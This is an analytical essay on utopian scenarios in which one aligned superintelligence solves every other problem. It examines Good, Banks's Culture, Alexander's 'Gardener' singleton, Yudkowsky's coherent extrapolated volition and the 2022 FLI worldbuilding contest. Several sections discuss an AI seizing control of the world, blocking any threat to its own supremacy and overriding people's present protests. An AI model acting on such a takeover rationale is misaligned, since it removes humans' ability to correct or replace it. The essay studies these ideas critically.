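# Utopian scenarios in which one aligned superintelligence solves every other problem

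## What the assumption says and how to test it

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition many writers follow, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. A superintelligence would therefore do physics better than the best physicists and negotiate better than the best diplomats.

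People have speculated since at least the 1950s about the good world that might follow from a superintelligence. Their descriptions appear in research proposals, novels, contest entries and essays by the heads of AI companies. Many of them assume that once its builders have *aligned* the superintelligence, which roughly means giving it the right goals, it will settle who gets what, how states get along, how to keep people from misusing AI, and who governs. This assumption is the *delegation premise*. It is attractive because it turns a long list of old political problems into one technical problem. Writers often leave it unstated, which makes it hard to see how much of the good world depends on it.

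### Two meanings of "aligned"

An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. It has *value alignment* if it pursues what is good for people in general, or what they would endorse on reflection. The two often coincide because most requests are harmless, but they conflict when the operators want something that is bad for everybody else.

Suppose a company owns a city's only reservoir, and during a drought its managers ask their AI how to make the most profit over the summer. An intent-aligned AI finds the most profitable price, at which rich districts keep watering their gardens while poor ones ration drinking water. A value-aligned AI looks for a way to keep everyone supplied, and may refuse the managers' request. The intent-aligned AI did what the managers asked, but their request was a bad one. The promise that one aligned superintelligence will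 solve the world's problems therefore requires either value alignment, or intent alignment plus operators who happen to want good things.

### The premise in four steps

Spelled out, the delegation premise runs:

1. Intelligence is what solves problems.
2. A superintelligence can therefore solve nearly all of them.
3. An aligned superintelligence will solve them.
4. So alignment is the only problem that matters beforehand.

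Step 3 needs the word "aligned" because a superintelligence able to solve a problem might not try to. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that arbitrarily high levels of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could understand poverty perfectly and have no interest in ending it. Müller and Cannon object that a really general intelligence would be able to reflect on its own goals and would seek ethical coherence, so it might not keep the goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that, in human history, people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. That seems a good answer, because if the one species known to have general intelligence can have dangerous goals, nobody should count on intelligent machines being free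 of them.

Step 4 is weaker because, even if everything above it is true, it also requires that nothing irreversible goes wrong before the *handoff*, the point at which humans leave the main decisions to AI systems. For example, a superintelligence can't prevent a war that states have already fought over who would build it. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse respond to the premise with a similar argument.

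### From Good's last invention to DeepMind's motto

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out most of the premise in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected machines to design better machines until people could hand them all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

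Three years later, Good (1962) extended the idea to politics in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could make useful political and economic suggestions. They would need to, because they would cause overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once their robots did the work. If the advice was sensible and came in impressive enough boxes, humanity would have "an effective deus ex machina". He wanted a single oracle under the control of the United Nations, which resembles what Bostrom later named a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If America and Russia each built a machine first, the two machines could hold a summit, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to join into one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

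The tone is half joking, but the scenario covers unemployment, superpower rivalry and world government, and in each case the machines' sound judgment replaces negotiation between people. Good gives no reason why Washington and Moscow would let their machines merge.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. In his most famous sentence, he called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits the condition, which appears in a fuller extract on Bookmate, an e-book service. The shortened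 sentence amounts to steps 1 and 2, the claim that enough intelligence solves everything. The condition brings it close to the whole delegation premise. The full sentence also goes one step further than most later versions, because Good expected the machine to solve the control problem too, so people would only have to make it docile enough to tell them the solution.

DeepMind's motto is the shortest statement of the idea. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled that the business plan he took to investors in 2010 was first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. After Google bought DeepMind, International Business Times reported the same words as the company's primary mission. Taken literally, the motto leaves out step 3, because it doesn't specify what the intelligence would be trying to do.

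But Hassabis doesn't take the slogan literally. He would delegate the science to AI and wants people to work on the rest. He told his Stanford audience that by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science and medicine, although he now expects AI to be useful far beyond them. Asked who would benefit from a world without scarcity, he said that it would be wrong for a few people, companies or nations to take the gains, and that economists and social scientists needed to come up with concrete answers now. He left questions of meaning and purpose to philosophers. He also described the competition between AI companies as a prisoners' dilemma, in which anyone who takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to a rival who doesn't. This is a *multipolar trap*, a competition in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off.

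### Is intelligence what's missing?

Some critics reject the premise at step 1. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He points out that cells metabolize slowly, so experiments on them take days or years however clever the experimenter is. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly grants that a very capable AI would speed up science, so his objection is mostly about pace. A defender of the premise can accept it and expect the cures somewhat later.

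The political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes a harder case in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners don't want anyone digging up the streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. Many places also have armed water mafias, who buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine may understand these obstacles, Fukuyama argues, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

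That is too strong if the machine has the social skills in Bostrom's definition. Much of the list is ordinary bargaining, and a superhuman negotiator might find a package that compensates the workers and the shopkeepers, and a lender to cover the minister's bill. Getting past the mafia, whose armed men profit from the shortage, takes force or a very large bribe, and whoever authorises that is governing the city. The mafia may also have its own AI, and an intent-aligned one would serve the mafia as faithfully as the mayor's serves the mayor. Better thinking would probably help this city more than Fukuyama allows, but at some point the problem becomes who has power over whom, which better thinking doesn't settle.

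Four problems of this sort matter most for judging a supposed utopia. *Distribution* is about who gets the wealth and the cures. *Geopolitics* is about how states get along when some have very powerful AI and others fear it. *Misuse* is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. *Governance* is about who decides and how others can remove them. A correct prediction of a protein's shape more or less settles that problem, but people who stand to lose from a proposed answer to any of these four can fully understand it and still refuse it.

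### Weakening the premise

The delegation premise needs a lot to go right, and there are three ways of asking for less.

*Partial alignment* means that the AI has only some of the intended goals, or that only some of the powerful AIs are aligned. In Fukuyama's city, the mayor's system might aim to relieve everyone's thirst while the water sellers' system aims to earn them revenue.

Under *contested alignment*, the AI follows its target, but people disagree about what the target should be. The city's AI may do exactly what its designers intended while farmers upstream and families downtown argue over whose needs come first. More intelligence won't necessarily settle the argument, because the two sides may agree on every fact.

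With a *single holder*, the aligned superintelligence answers to one person, company, committee or state. If it answers to the mayor, the city gets its water as long as the mayor is decent, but the mayor could also use it to end elections permanently. The danger is *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, becomes practically impossible to reverse.

A *dependency test* applies these weakenings to the good outcomes in a depicted world. The reader lists the outcomes, identifies what causes each one in the story, and then weakens the delegation premise one way at a time to see whether the outcome would still occur. For example, if poverty ends because voters passed a tax, the tax could survive considerable trouble with the AI. But if the AI ended poverty because that was one of its goals, the outcome depends on those goals and on the people who can change them.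 The test separates outcomes that follow from alignment from those that need additional work. It doesn't measure how likely the story is.

### The Culture as a worked case

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of science-fiction novels in the Culture, a civilisation that humans share with far more intelligent machines. The Culture suits the test because Banks also explained how it works in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), which K. MacLeod posted to the internet at Banks's request. The essay describes some thirty trillion people, most of whom live on artificial habitats. The most common kind is the Orbital, a ring about three million kilometres across that circles a star. The most powerful machines, the Minds, run the starships and many of the Orbitals. Banks describes the status of people aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

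Banks says little about alignment. He concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their creators, but says "the design of their software may be amenable to optimization in this regard" and thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help. Later he lists what the designers (other AIs, for nearly all of the Culture's history) build into a new AI. It should want to live, to experience things and to understand, and it should find existence rewarding, but the list doesn't include kindness to humans. The essay therefore barely explains why the Minds are good, so we have to take their goodwill as given and test what it achieves.

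Superintelligence contributes less to the Culture's material plenty than one might expect. According to Banks, a machine well below the level of consciousness can do any job, and the Culture's AIs regard a factory computer as a glorified calculator. Producing the goods therefore takes excellent automation but not superintelligence. The Minds coordinate the work. An Orbital's controlling AI, housed in the Hub at the centre of the ring, runs, or helps to run, transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications for a population that can reach fifty billion. Without it the factories would still work, but somebody else would have to do the planning. Banks believed that planned economies could outperform markets, and he blamed the failures of real ones on the absence of ordinary citizens from the planning. Because the Culture has Minds, he never has to consider whether fifty billion citizens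 could do the planning without one.

Administration depends more heavily on the machines. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, and every citizen has one vote. On local questions, everyone the outcome may reasonably affect can take part, including machines. A Hub or another supervisory machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Voting could continue without Minds, but carrying out the results would require a civil service, whose offices and careers would attract the people the Culture tries to keep away from power. One of its few strict rules is that the more someone wants power, the less access to it they should have, and this rule is much easier to keep when machines do the executive work.

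The Culture also has to keep people safe, which it does without laws. It offers a murderer treatment and assigns a *slap-drone*, a machine that follows the person for life to prevent another murder. Would-be tyrants mostly end up playing elaborate games. One who still insists on ruling may take a starship and look for a backward planet, but Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, is free to follow and stop any harm. A slap-drone needs patience more than great intelligence, so a much weaker AI could probably do its job. Stopping a rogue starship takes superior force, which a civilisation without Minds would have to find elsewhere. A few of the Culture's AIs turn out with similar personality problems, so partial alignment already occurs there on a small scale. The other AIs offer them a redesign, a more limited role, or exile under supervision. This works because few AIs are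 faulty, and it would work poorly if half of them were.

Much would remain without the Minds. People in the Culture inherit altered genes that free them from hereditary disease and let them live 350 to 400 years, and those genes would keep working. People can also change sex over about a year. Banks argues that this keeps the sexes equal, because if a society treated one sex better, more and more people would switch to it until the pressure for reform became irresistible.

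Banks also argues that living in space shapes how a society is organized. Ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient, so a distant state can't easily control them, while the people inside depend on one another to stay alive. He thinks the long-run result is "socialism within, anarchy without", whatever the economic conditions at the start. If he is right, the Culture's social order doesn't come from its AIs. But the theory is doubtful. Mutual dependence also gives enormous power to whoever controls the air supply, and Banks himself calls the break from the old states the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history, when the forces of repression could have won.

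Critics disagree on the same question. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* treats the Minds as the technology that makes the Culture possible. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) argues that Banks imagined a future changed first by cultural evolution and only secondarily by technology. The essay's evidence partly supports both views. The Culture's equality and manners come largely from habit, genes and upbringing, while its effortless administration and much of its safety come from the Minds.

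A single holder of power would do more damage to the Culture than the loss of a few Minds. Banks deliberately excludes such a holder by spreading power very widely and having each of the largest ships contain everything that the Culture knows. If every Hub answered to one committee instead, the factories would run just as well and the ballots could continue, but the machines that carry out the results would take their orders from the committee, and nobody outside it could make them do otherwise.

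Even at full strength, the Minds don't secure peace between the Culture and its neighbours. The galaxy contains a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations, and the Minds' goodwill doesn't bind any of them. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes Special Circumstances, a branch of Contact, as the Culture's "dirty tricks section". The Minds' good values don't remove the motive for covert intervention and may well strengthen it, because a powerful civilisation that cares about strangers and is confident that it knows better than their rulers has a standing reason to interfere. People in the Culture grow up learning that others elsewhere are still suffering, and in Banks's account they need Contact's good works to feel useful at all.

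The Culture's people and machines all lived under the same benevolent Minds, but they split over whether to fight the Idiran War, a major conflict with a rival power. Ships and habitats voted independently. The minority declared itself neutral and became the Peace faction, which still had millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals long after the war. Despite the Minds' superhuman intelligence, the two sides did not agree on when force is justified, and many in the faction preferred to stay outside the Culture as long as the majority would not renounce using force in the future.

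## A single guardian acting on humanity's wishes

Banks spread the Culture's power among many Minds. Other writers have put a single superintelligence in charge of everything, because they think competition between many powers is the danger. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made a well-known case for one guardian in *Meditations on Moloch*. Ten years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed a goal for such a guardian in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

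### A lake full of fish farms

Alexander asks why people maintain systems they all hate. He blames multipolar traps, which he personifies as Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whose name he takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

A thousand farms raise fish in the same lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before costs. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month. The table gives one farm's monthly profit.

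| | This farm runs a filter | This farm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 other farms run filters | $700 | $999 |
| None of the other farms runs a filter | −$299 | $0 |

Each farm gains $299 by disconnecting its filter, whatever the others do, because it saves $300 and loses only $1 to its own waste. The other farms lose $999 between them, but the owner doesn't bear that loss. All thousand owners face the same choice, so they all disconnect and earn nothing, although each would prefer the $700 they would earn if they all ran filters. They could sign a pact to do so, but a farm would earn the most by being the only one to break it.

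Alexander gives fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and political corruption. In each, people compete for one thing, such as profit or votes, and someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else that people value. Those who make the sacrifice win, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone is in the same relative position as before, and what they sacrificed is gone.

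### Why no institution seems safe

A government could fix the lake by fining anyone who disconnects a filter, and Alexander agrees that governments solve many traps this way. They combine rules with a means of enforcing them, as do schools, guilds, religions and criminal gangs. But he worries that the people who make up these institutions are themselves competing. An official who wants to cut subsidies to big companies may lose the companies' campaign donations, and then the election, to a rival who keeps the subsidies. Members of the US Congress look after their own districts at the country's expense because that gets them re-elected. By his figures, 9% of Americans liked Congress, while 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person.

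A country that somehow escaped all this would still face pressure from other countries. If it bans a dangerous technology or protects its workers at some cost, countries that don't can outcompete it. It then has to copy them, lose to them, or spend more and more on keeping them out.

One ruler without competitors would avoid the traps that competition creates. Alexander thinks this is the real argument for monarchy, since a king who has permanently won has no reason to sacrifice anything to stay ahead. But his subjects would then depend on his whims. With central control "you risk Stalin", yet people can't escape the traps without it.

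He thinks life is bearable today because four things hold competition back. Spare resources let people make time for art and friendship. Physical limits, such as workers' need for sleep, restrict how badly employers can treat them. Companies and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. And people sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all four. Minds that could copy themselves would multiply until they had used up the spare resources, and robots don't need sleep. A company whose robots do all the work would have no workers to please, and unemployed people with no money couldn't be its customers. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without governing well. Coordination would become useless once a superintelligence held more than half of all the power.

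Alexander concludes that people can keep what they value only if they install "a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligence that shares human values. It could succeed where kings fail because machines that design smarter machines may improve so quickly that one gets far ahead of everybody else. It could then permanently stop all competition, including for its own position. He takes this scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

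The Gardener is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as having an agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A world government or global dictatorship with those two powers would also be a singleton, so Alexander's argument needs the further claim that no human institution could ever gain that position and hold it without falling into traps of its own. He supports this claim by pointing out that every institution is full of competing people, whereas a superintelligence might be a single agent with a single set of goals.

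The Gardener can help the farmers on the lake because it can force every farm to use filters. The farmers already know that filters would make them all richer, so a cleverer adviser couldn't help them. Fukuyama objects that a superintelligence would understand an armed water mafia but couldn't overcome it. This objection doesn't work against Alexander, whose superintelligence is stronger than anyone else. But if peace comes from a monopoly of force, a singleton with terrible goals would end arms races just as effectively as one with good goals.

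### Getting out without a guardian

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people already escape many of these traps. One of Alexander's extreme examples is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who breaks or criticises the rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody dares to stop. According to Nintil, it wouldn't last, because somebody would tell their family over dinner that it was nonsense, the relatives would agree not to kill each other, and the agreement would spread to other households. In ordinary life, too, people care somewhat about each other's interests, rival companies merge, and most people who could cheat each other expect to meet again.

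The farmers' incentives change when they face the same choice every month. Suppose they all know that if anyone disconnects a filter, everybody else will disconnect next month and never reconnect. A farmer who disconnects makes $999 once and nothing afterwards, while a farmer who sticks to the pact makes $700 every month. If a dollar next month is worth *d* dollars today, the steady income is worth 700/(1 − *d*), which is more than 999 when *d* exceeds about 0.3. So the pact holds unless the farmers are so impatient that they would rather have 30 cents now than a dollar in a month. They do have to notice when someone pollutes, and under this threat a single broken filter could ruin everyone, so a sensible pact would use fines first. The farmers could also end up in a worse situation where they all pollute for ever, because nobody gains by being the first to stop if everyone expects the others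 to continue.

This is good evidence that people can escape traps, but Alexander claims that they won't manage it for much longer. People have mostly succeeded when they had roughly equal power, could watch each other, and would deal with each other again. A race to build the first superintelligence may lack all of these conditions, since the winner might never need anyone's cooperation again.

Several readers of Alexander's essay objected to his king because a real monarch's power is never permanently secure. He needs generals, officials and tax collectors, has to keep rewarding them, and has to worry that one of them will try to replace him. Even Stalin needed the army and the party. The objection is right about kings, but a superintelligence that runs its own machines doesn't need generals. That makes it look more suitable as a ruler, but also makes it more dangerous, because generals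 sometimes stop a ruler by refusing to fire on a crowd.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this danger in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He equates the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton and observes that Alexander, despite calling the choice between tyranny and traps a really hard problem, in the end "will risk Stalin". Carlsmith connects this willingness to a very abstract picture of the world, in which an agent is just a set of values plus some amount of power. On that picture, there is nothing wrong with an agent seizing control of everything, as long as it has the right values. But people who set out to redesign an economy or a city from above have often done great harm while meaning well, and partly in response, societies developed checks and balances, individual rights and a general suspicion of anyone who wants that much power.

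These safeguards are valuable because they still work when people have trusted the wrong ruler. Carlsmith doesn't claim that they settle the matter, and he shares the fear of misaligned AI. How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on the alternative. Some risk may be justified if civilisation would otherwise destroy itself, but not if the alternative is a lake with a few polluted corners. Carlsmith also notes that Alexander's argument depends on how badly good behaviour fares in competition and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate, which are both empirical questions. If such minds could make agreements and check that everyone was keeping them, they might escape the traps without a single ruler. Alexander's "only way" is therefore much too strong, although his warning about technology still stands.

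### What the guardian should want

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes Yudkowsky's original plan as building such a guardian, a self-improving "Friendly AI" that would take over the world, first to stop anyone else's dangerous AI and then to deliver a utopia of human values. In the 2004 essay, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky asked what goal to give it. He considered this easier than designing a goal system that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. He also found the subject so distracting that people on his mailing list had to donate $10 to the institute to speculate about the results for 48 hours.

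He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolating* someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions. Under the proposal, called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the AI would do this for humanity as a whole.

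Under the better conditions, people would know more, think faster, be more the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". Fred needs to know more when he chooses between the boxes. Thinking faster includes thinking better, so people would see the simple plan that another week of thought would have shown them. To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred hates a man called Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition is there because people form their values in company, so the AI shouldn't model what Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

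The guardian acts on the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, and gives the programmers no more weight than anyone else. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence that does what they intend, and who honestly fear making a moral mistake. They wouldn't listen if he told them to adopt his values, but he could ask them to distrust their present selves and consult all of humanity. They could ask the same of him, so he follows that advice himself.

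To combine the results, the AI looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement without strong disagreement to cancel it. It weighs how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant, wiser selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. The AI shouldn't make people eat cheesecake now, but it might stop them from destroying it.

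Where people's wishes don't converge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to read, it calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing.

Yudkowsky intends all of this as a starting procedure, whose first task is to work out what humanity would want in its place. That might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. He revised the plan before finishing the essay, because he had come to think that a big enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure completely, because a built-in duty to compromise would be almost impossible to remove later. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs therefore might not belong in the starting version. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it.

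The revision leaves minorities unprotected. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would care about being nice even after that reflection. The other 80% might adopt a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the procedure. He calls this a real possibility but still won't write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thinks that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He expects that if he tried to list ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he allows is a *Last Judge*, a person who can only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

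Someone has to appoint the judge, and a judge who can only approve or reject a world as a whole must either accept one that contains an atrocity or give up everything else in it, including the cures.

### Three people who can't settle on an answer

Yudkowsky mentions ageing as a rule of nature he would like to see changed. Suppose the guardian has worked out what three people would want done about ageing if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought for as long as they liked. The guardian could abolish ageing for everyone, let each person choose, or leave human lifespans alone.

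Ruth thinks death from old age is bad. She would abolish ageing for everyone, and would rather let people choose than leave lifespans alone. Omar cares most about freedom, so he wants people to choose, and he would rather leave lifespans alone than force anyone to become ageless. Ines cares about people sharing a common fate. She wants to leave lifespans alone, and her second choice is to abolish ageing for everyone, because she most fears a world where some people age and their neighbours don't.

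| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Abolish | Choose | Leave alone |
| Omar | Choose | Leave alone | Abolish |
| Ines | Leave alone | Abolish | Choose |

Ruth and Ines prefer abolishing ageing to letting people choose. Ruth and Omar prefer letting people choose to leaving lifespans alone. Omar and Ines prefer leaving lifespans alone to abolishing ageing. This is a *majority cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the guardian picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

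The guardian could hold two votes in a row, but the result would depend on their order. If "abolish" meets "choose" first, "abolish" wins and then loses to "leave alone". If "choose" meets "leave alone" first, "choose" wins and then loses to "abolish". The guardian could instead award two points for a first choice and one for a second, but every option would score three. Yudkowsky's idea of counting how strongly people feel would break the tie. If Omar's points count double, "choose" wins with five, and doubling Ruth's or Ines's points instead makes her favourite win. The result therefore depends on how someone decides to compare the strength of Omar's feelings with that of Ruth's.

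Better voting rules won't remove the difficulty in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

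Leaving the options open doesn't help either, because people keep ageing while the guardian waits. That is Ines's first choice, but the other two would prefer having a choice. Giving objections more weight than requests doesn't help, because each option is someone's last choice.

### Would reflection bring people together?

If thoughtful people nearly always ended up with the same values, such cycles would hardly matter. Yudkowsky guesses that wishes converge best where the need is most obvious, and there are good reasons to expect a fair amount of convergence. Many disagreements are about facts, like Fred's mistake about the boxes. Two people who argue about whether a new tax will eliminate jobs may want the same outcome. Humans also share much of their psychology, and most have some wish to be better than they are. Moral views have also changed in ways that few people would now reverse.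 Yudkowsky recalls that Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and he expects some of today's normal practices to look just as bad to later generations.

History is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Wars, laws and schools, as well as arguments, changed people's minds about slavery, and nobody can rerun the last two centuries to see where reflection alone would have led. Reflection can also make people disagree more. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may develop in any of several directions, and hundreds of later choices depend on which one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different possible future versions of one person would probably write different AIs.

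The outcome could also depend on how the AI sets up the procedure. To model people who have grown up together for longer, the AI has to decide who talks to whom and for how long, and a persuasive person who joins the imagined conversation early could change the result. Yudkowsky accepts that several reasonable starting procedures might lead to different stable outcomes, and he doesn't much mind as long as each is a nice place to live. But the difference would matter a great deal to a believer whose religion flourishes in one outcome and dies out in another.

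The LessWrong Wiki lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the main problems with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Partial convergence seems most likely. Hardly anyone, on reflection, wants a pandemic or an asteroid impact, and Ruth, Omar and Ines would all agree to stop both. They disagree about ageing because they rank freedom, life and a shared fate differently, and they would have no reason to agree even if they knew more.

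### Looking for a fair process

People may well never agree about morality, so the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely. Theorists would then need a process for choosing an AI's values that doesn't let some people impose their views on everyone else, but they wouldn't need to discover which moral theory is true.

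Gabriel also doubts that builders can solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values they like afterwards, an assumption he calls the simple thesis. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, meaning they try to maximise a numerical reward over time. That method suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, which tell people to maximise the total good. It suits rights less well, since a right forbids certain treatment of a person even when the total would go up. If he is correct, engineers may be settling part of the moral question by choosing a training method, before anyone else has a say. Letting the AI learn values from human behaviour still requires moral choices, because someone has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out, say, sociopaths.

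Political philosophy offers several candidates for a fair process, but none of them resolves the cycle over ageing. One is to look for principles that people with very different moral outlooks already share, such as basic human rights, but Ruth, Omar and Ines may share no principle that decides the question. Another is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, but even then the three could disagree about whether freedom matters more than a common fate. A third is to hold a vote, but voting produced the cycle.

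A fair process can still help people accept a result they didn't want. Suppose the three of them draw lots to fix the order of the votes, and agree to hold the votes again in twenty years. Two of them will still prefer something else to the winner, but they can see that nobody rigged the procedure, and they will get another chance. People who lose an election accept the result for roughly the same reasons, even if they haven't changed their minds.

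People also disagree about fairness. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who says it is fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky responds by accepting only general advice, with the adviser's own name deleted. This rules out Dennis's claim, but not those of Ruth, Omar or Ines, none of whom asks for special treatment. Still, people who can't agree on ageing may be able to agree on drawing lots, so they have a better chance of finding a shared process than a shared morality. But they would have to do a lot of political work themselves, probably before the guardian is running, and delegating to the guardian was supposed to spare them that work.

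### When people dispute the target

Contested alignment would damage some parts of the guardian's promised world much more than others.

Disagreement barely affects multipolar traps. In a trap everyone prefers the same alternative, as all thousand farmers prefer $700 to nothing, so a guardian with almost any goal that includes the farmers' welfare would make them use filters. Alexander mentions other improvements that few people would oppose, such as halving every country's military and spending the savings on infrastructure. People would disagree only when the gains can be divided in different ways. For example, the guardian could exempt one farm, which would then make $999 while the others made $699. All would still be far better off than before, but they would quarrel about who gets the exemption.

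The guardian would also still protect people from disasters, because nearly everyone wants that and, under Yudkowsky's rules, preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. It would probably still provide most cures for the same reason. But some medicine, such as a cure for ageing, would change what a human life is, and in those cases the guardian would have to take sides.

Peace is secure once the guardian is in charge, but until then disagreement over its goals gives people a reason to fight. Yudkowsky proposed including everyone partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He admits he doesn't know whether two equally cautious projects would find something to fight about. A government that expects the guardian to dissolve its borders or its state religion may well prefer going to war to allowing the launch, and its reason to attack grows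 stronger the more convinced it is that the guardian will work.

How the AI distributes resources and rights depends almost entirely on its target. Informed people disagree about how much each person should get, whose claims count, whether chimpanzees have a vote, and what a majority may do to a minority. CEV would settle these questions according to humanity's extrapolated wishes. Where those wishes conflict, whoever designed the rules for combining them decides, or the small group that controls the AI does.

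The greatest loss under a single guardian is the ability to change course. Yudkowsky wants the programmers to be able to switch the AI off until the last decision, after which they have no special role, and he expects CEV to replace itself or shut down if people would want that on reflection. He also says that CEV has no moral authority, so people are free to keep disagreeing with it. But a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including people who want to give it a different target. The AI weighs their present protest against what it predicts they would want if they were wiser, and may follow the prediction when the two conflict.

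## Worlds written for the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest

Alexander and Yudkowsky mostly describe what a guardian would do once it was running, and say much less about how the world would get there without a war. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, offered prizes for accounts of how it might. Entrants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) had existed for at least five years. AGI usually means an AI that can do nearly any mental task about as well as a person, so a world can have AGI without a superintelligence.

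### The rules and the questions

The contest rules in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* fixed much of the setting. By 2045, AI is changing the world one sector at a time. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Each world had to be plausible and attractive, but it didn't have to be the most likely one.

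The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered a first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000. The judges could also award up to five prizes of up to $2,000 each. These prizes add up to at most $70,000, although FLI advertised more than $100,000. According to FLI's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries entered, and 20 teams became finalists.

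Each team wrote a year-by-year timeline and two short stories, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered fourteen questions, mostly in fewer than 250 words each. Five of the questions bear directly on the delegation premise:

- How has AGI stayed safe and under control?
- Is one AI system far more powerful than the rest, or are there several of similar ability?
- How did the world avoid AI arms races and wars?
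- Who makes national decisions in the US, the EU and China, and how has AI changed that?
- Is wealth more or less equal than in 2022, and how did it get that way?

An author who wanted to credit AI with solving everything would have had to do so five times. FLI also asked for a new social institution and a new technology other than AI, so every complete entry had to include some progress that didn't come directly from AI. But another question asked for a major problem that AI had solved.

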